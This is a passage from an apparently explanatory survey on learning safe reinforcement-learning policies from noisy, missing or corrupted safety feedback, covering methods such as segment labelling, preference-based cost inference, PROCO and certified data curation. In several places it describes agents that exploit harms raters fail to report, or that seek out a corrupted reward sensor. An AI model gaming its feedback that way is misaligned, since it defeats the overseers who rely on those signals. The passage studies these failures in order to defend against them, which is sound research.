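The correction assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Gupta and Joshi report that a forward version of it raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker rejected correct answers in certain formats. It failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own typical mistakes, even when given the true error rates. They found no test of either version against errors that a policy can learn to trigger. With such errors, the correction could even do damage, because an agent that discovered a kind of harm nobody reports would earn the credit of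 0.51 each time it caused that harm.

### Blaming harmless steps for a harmful episode

Designers often lack a label for each step because asking people to judge every step is too expensive. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), an evaluator watches an episode in segments and marks a segment unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. Each step then gets its segment's label, and a network learns from these labels which steps are harmful.

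If the evaluator makes no mistakes, this method labels every harmful step as harmful, but it also mislabels harmless steps that share a segment with a harmful one. Suppose each step independently has a 1 percent chance of being harmful. A harmless step is then mislabeled about 9 percent of the time in segments of 10 steps and about 63 percent of the time in segments of 100.

The network classifies a step as harmful if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. In the example, harmless steps meet this condition once segments are longer than about 70 steps. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough feedback, the inferred cost can be too high but never too low. A policy that keeps the inferred cost within the limit therefore also keeps the true cost within it.

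They compared this method with training on the true cost function. In the simulated tasks below, the evaluator gave one label for each whole episode. Violations are the share of steps that broke the safety rule.

| Task | Reward, true cost | Violations, true cost | Reward, inferred cost | Violations, inferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 45.3 | 0.40% | 36.4 | 1.90% |
| Car Circle | 14.3 | 0.84% | 9.4 | 0.54% |
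| HalfCheetah | 2,787 | 0.42% | 2,113 | 0.06% |
| Walker2d | 2,947 | 0.16% | 2,783 | 0.05% |

The inferred costs usually led to low violation rates but also lower rewards. Part of the reward gap arises because the comparison uses the best run with the true cost but the average of six runs with the inferred cost. In Car Circle, where the inferred cost was a large overestimate, loosening the cost limit improved the reward. This is safe only if designers loosen the limit by no more than the size of the overestimate, which they cannot know in advance.

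A program generated all the feedback from the true cost function, so the experiment does not show what happens when an evaluator misses harm. The method classifies a step by the label that most of its segments receive, so misses change the classification only when they are frequent enough to change that label. Suppose a certain kind of step is the only harmful thing in its segments. If the evaluator overlooks it 40 percent of the time, most of its segments are still labeled unsafe, and the network learns that it is harmful. At 60 percent, the network learns that it is safe, and the guarantee fails.

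### Understating rare, large costs

Comparisons can produce the opposite bias. The standard way to learn from them is the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability that people judge one episode safer than another depends on the difference in cost between the two episodes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* points out that a model can rank every episode correctly and still get the average cost wrong. True costs are often very uneven because one accident leads to others, while the fitted costs tend to be spread symmetrically.

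For example, suppose eight of ten episodes have a cost of 10, one has a cost of 20 and one has a cost of 200. The average is 30, which exceeds a limit of 25. If a fitted model gives the worst episode a cost of 40 and leaves the others unchanged, it preserves the ranking, but the average falls to 14 and the policy appears to be well within the limit.

The remedy adds a label recording whether each episode broke the limit. Ordinary training pushes the score of an unsafe episode above zero, while the new method pushes it above a higher value, δ. If the score is zero and δ is 2, the push is 0.88 instead of 0.50. The paper proves that unsafe episodes receive higher scores with this method throughout training, and reports better safety and reward than earlier methods on simulated tasks.

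The higher scores do not measure how bad an episode was, since an episode just over the limit has the same target as a disastrous one. Too large a δ would make the policy overcautious. The method also assumes error-free feedback, because it labels an episode safe only if its true cost was within the limit. If a real rater mislabeled a harmless episode as unsafe, the method would push that episode's score above δ too.

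### When the learner itself underestimates harm

An agent can underestimate danger even if every label is correct. Many algorithms train a *cost critic*, a network that predicts the future cost of each action, and then favour actions with low predictions. Some predictions are low only by chance, and the agent tends to pick those actions. If two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each prediction is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12, the lower of the two predictions averages 9.

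In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that two existing algorithms consistently predicted less cost than the average over 1,000 episodes in several simulated environments. Their own method, MICE, stores the states in which the agent incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It increases the extra cost when predictions have been too low and reduces it when they have been too high. The researchers report far fewer constraint violations during training, with rewards similar to those of other methods.

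MICE does not correct wrong labels. Unrecorded harms never enter its memory, and false alarms make the agent avoid harmless states nearby. Designers can detect the learner's errors by comparing predicted cost with recorded cost, and labeling errors by comparing recorded cost with the results of an audit.

### Deliberate over-reporting

Some designers raise the false-alarm rate on purpose. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) deals with logs that contain almost no harm, for instance because people stopped the robot whenever it was about to hit something. Its method, PROCO, gives a language model a description of the safety rule and instructs it to write a cost function that is stricter than the rule. The function must flag all the known unsafe examples (at most 100) and a share of the safe ones within a range the designers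 choose. If it doesn't, the language model tries again.

PROCO finds states from which harm can no longer be avoided by simulating what would happen after each recorded state, using a model of the environment learned from the log. The simulation becomes less accurate with every step. Over-reporting helps because, if the cost function also flags states close to a collision, the simulation reaches a flagged state in fewer steps and accumulates less error. On logs with only safe data, PROCO improved the safety measure of existing algorithms by more than 400 percent.

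Suppose the chosen range is 10 to 30 percent. If false alarms occurred uniformly at that rate, an agent with a 5 percent limit would decline everything. PROCO's false alarms cluster around real hazards, so they interfere with tasks that require going near one but let the agent work elsewhere. For example, a warehouse robot that must stay half a metre from every shelf can't use an aisle narrower than a metre, however carefully it drives. Some of the extra flags are correct, though, since some of the recorded states were safe only because a person stepped in.

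Catching every known example is also weak evidence of a low miss rate, because the language model may have revised the function until it caught them all.

### Certifying the training data

Another approach trains on labels that may be poor and checks the result with a small set of better ones. In *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026), a network learns from comparisons of short clips and gives each recorded episode a safety score. A policy then learns to imitate the highest-scoring episodes. To decide how many episodes to include, designers label 200 randomly chosen ones by whether each exceeded its penalty limit.

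The procedure starts with the top 15 percent of episodes and tests whether more than a quarter of them could be unsafe. About 30 of the 200 labelled episodes will be in this group, and the group passes if no more than 4 of those are unsafe. The procedure then tests larger groups until one fails, and certifies the last one that passed. If the first group fails, it certifies nothing. The procedure has at most a 10 percent chance of certifying a group in which more than a quarter of the episodes are unsafe.

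The resulting policies stayed within the cost limit on 12 of 15 simulated tasks, the same number as when Haroon and Fleming trained policies on all the truly safe episodes. The procedure issued a certificate for only four tasks and used an uncertified selection for the rest. The certificate covers the training data, not the policy's behaviour. With a classifier trained only on the 200 labels, policies stayed within the limit on 11 tasks, so the comparisons added little.

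Wrong comparisons do not invalidate a certificate, because the proof only requires that the scores be fixed before anyone draws the 200 episodes. The 10 percent bound would still hold if raters had reversed many comparisons, but dangerous episodes would rank higher, so the procedure would issue fewer certificates and the policies would probably be worse.

Errors in the 200 labels undermine the certificate. To avoid such errors, Haroon and Fleming used the simulator's own cost function for these labels. If raters missed 40 percent of unsafe episodes and raised no false alarms, a certified limit of 25 percent unsafe episodes would allow a true share of about 42 percent. False alarms cause unnecessary refusals. If raters wrongly flagged 10 percent of safe episodes, the first group would fail about 18 percent of the time even if it contained no unsafe episodes.

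When the errors are uniform, designers can convert the 25 percent in the test like any other limit. With the error rates in the running example, it becomes 21.5 percent. This conversion is not enough if the comparisons and the 200 labels miss the same kind of harm. If no rater notices lost archive files, episodes full of archive deletions will receive high safety scores, and the labels will confirm those scores. The miss rate among the selected episodes could then be far higher than in the log as a whole. Designers should therefore use a different and more reliable method for the 200 labels, and measure its error rates on the selected episodes.

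### Why no learner can succeed in general

All these methods assume something about how the labels go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that some such assumption is unavoidable. Its example is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes might be the false one, and the robot can't tell from its observations which reward is false.

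The proof pairs every possible world with one in which good and bad states are swapped, but sensor errors make the learner see exactly the same rewards. The learner must behave identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two always add up to the same total, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. Any learner's worst-case shortfall from the best possible result is therefore at least half that of the worst learner.

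Limiting the number of false rewards is not enough. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can settle on one of the worst states even when it knows that most states are good and only two have false rewards, because it can't tell which rewards are false.

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) also assumes that true rewards change gradually between neighbouring states, so that a false reward stands out. In a small grid world, an ordinary agent collected a recorded reward of 73 but a true reward of 48. An agent that detected and replaced the suspicious rewards reached 64, the same as one trained on true rewards, although it needed 1.8 times as many episodes. Like other methods that compare similar cases, this one would miss the unreported harm in archives.

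Everitt and colleagues propose a different remedy, *decoupled feedback*, in which the agent can learn about one state while in another. In their example, there are two states, each with a reward of either 0 or 1, and the agent knows that feedback is unreliable in at most one of them.

| Kind of feedback | What the agent observes in state 1 | What it observes in state 2 | Possible true rewards (state 1, state 2) |
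|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, either observation could be false, and the agent knows only that they are not both false. Decoupled feedback gives the agent the same report about both states in two places. The report could be wrong only if feedback were unreliable in both places, and the agent knows that at least one place is reliable.

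More generally, the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a place known to be reliable or from more than twice as many places as could be unreliable. In the second case, most of the observations must be correct. While the robot is in the kitchen, it could learn the truth about the shower from a person who judges a recording of the shower. For the file-deletion agent, an investigator could check the backups for lost archive files instead of waiting for complaints.

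This result assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives feedback, not on what the feedback is about. That is plausible for a sensor that fails in the shower but less plausible for human judgement, and Everitt and colleagues suggest analysing human errors under other assumptions. For example, if every investigator believes that old archive files don't matter, the agent will receive the same wrong answer about archives wherever it is, and a majority vote won't correct it.
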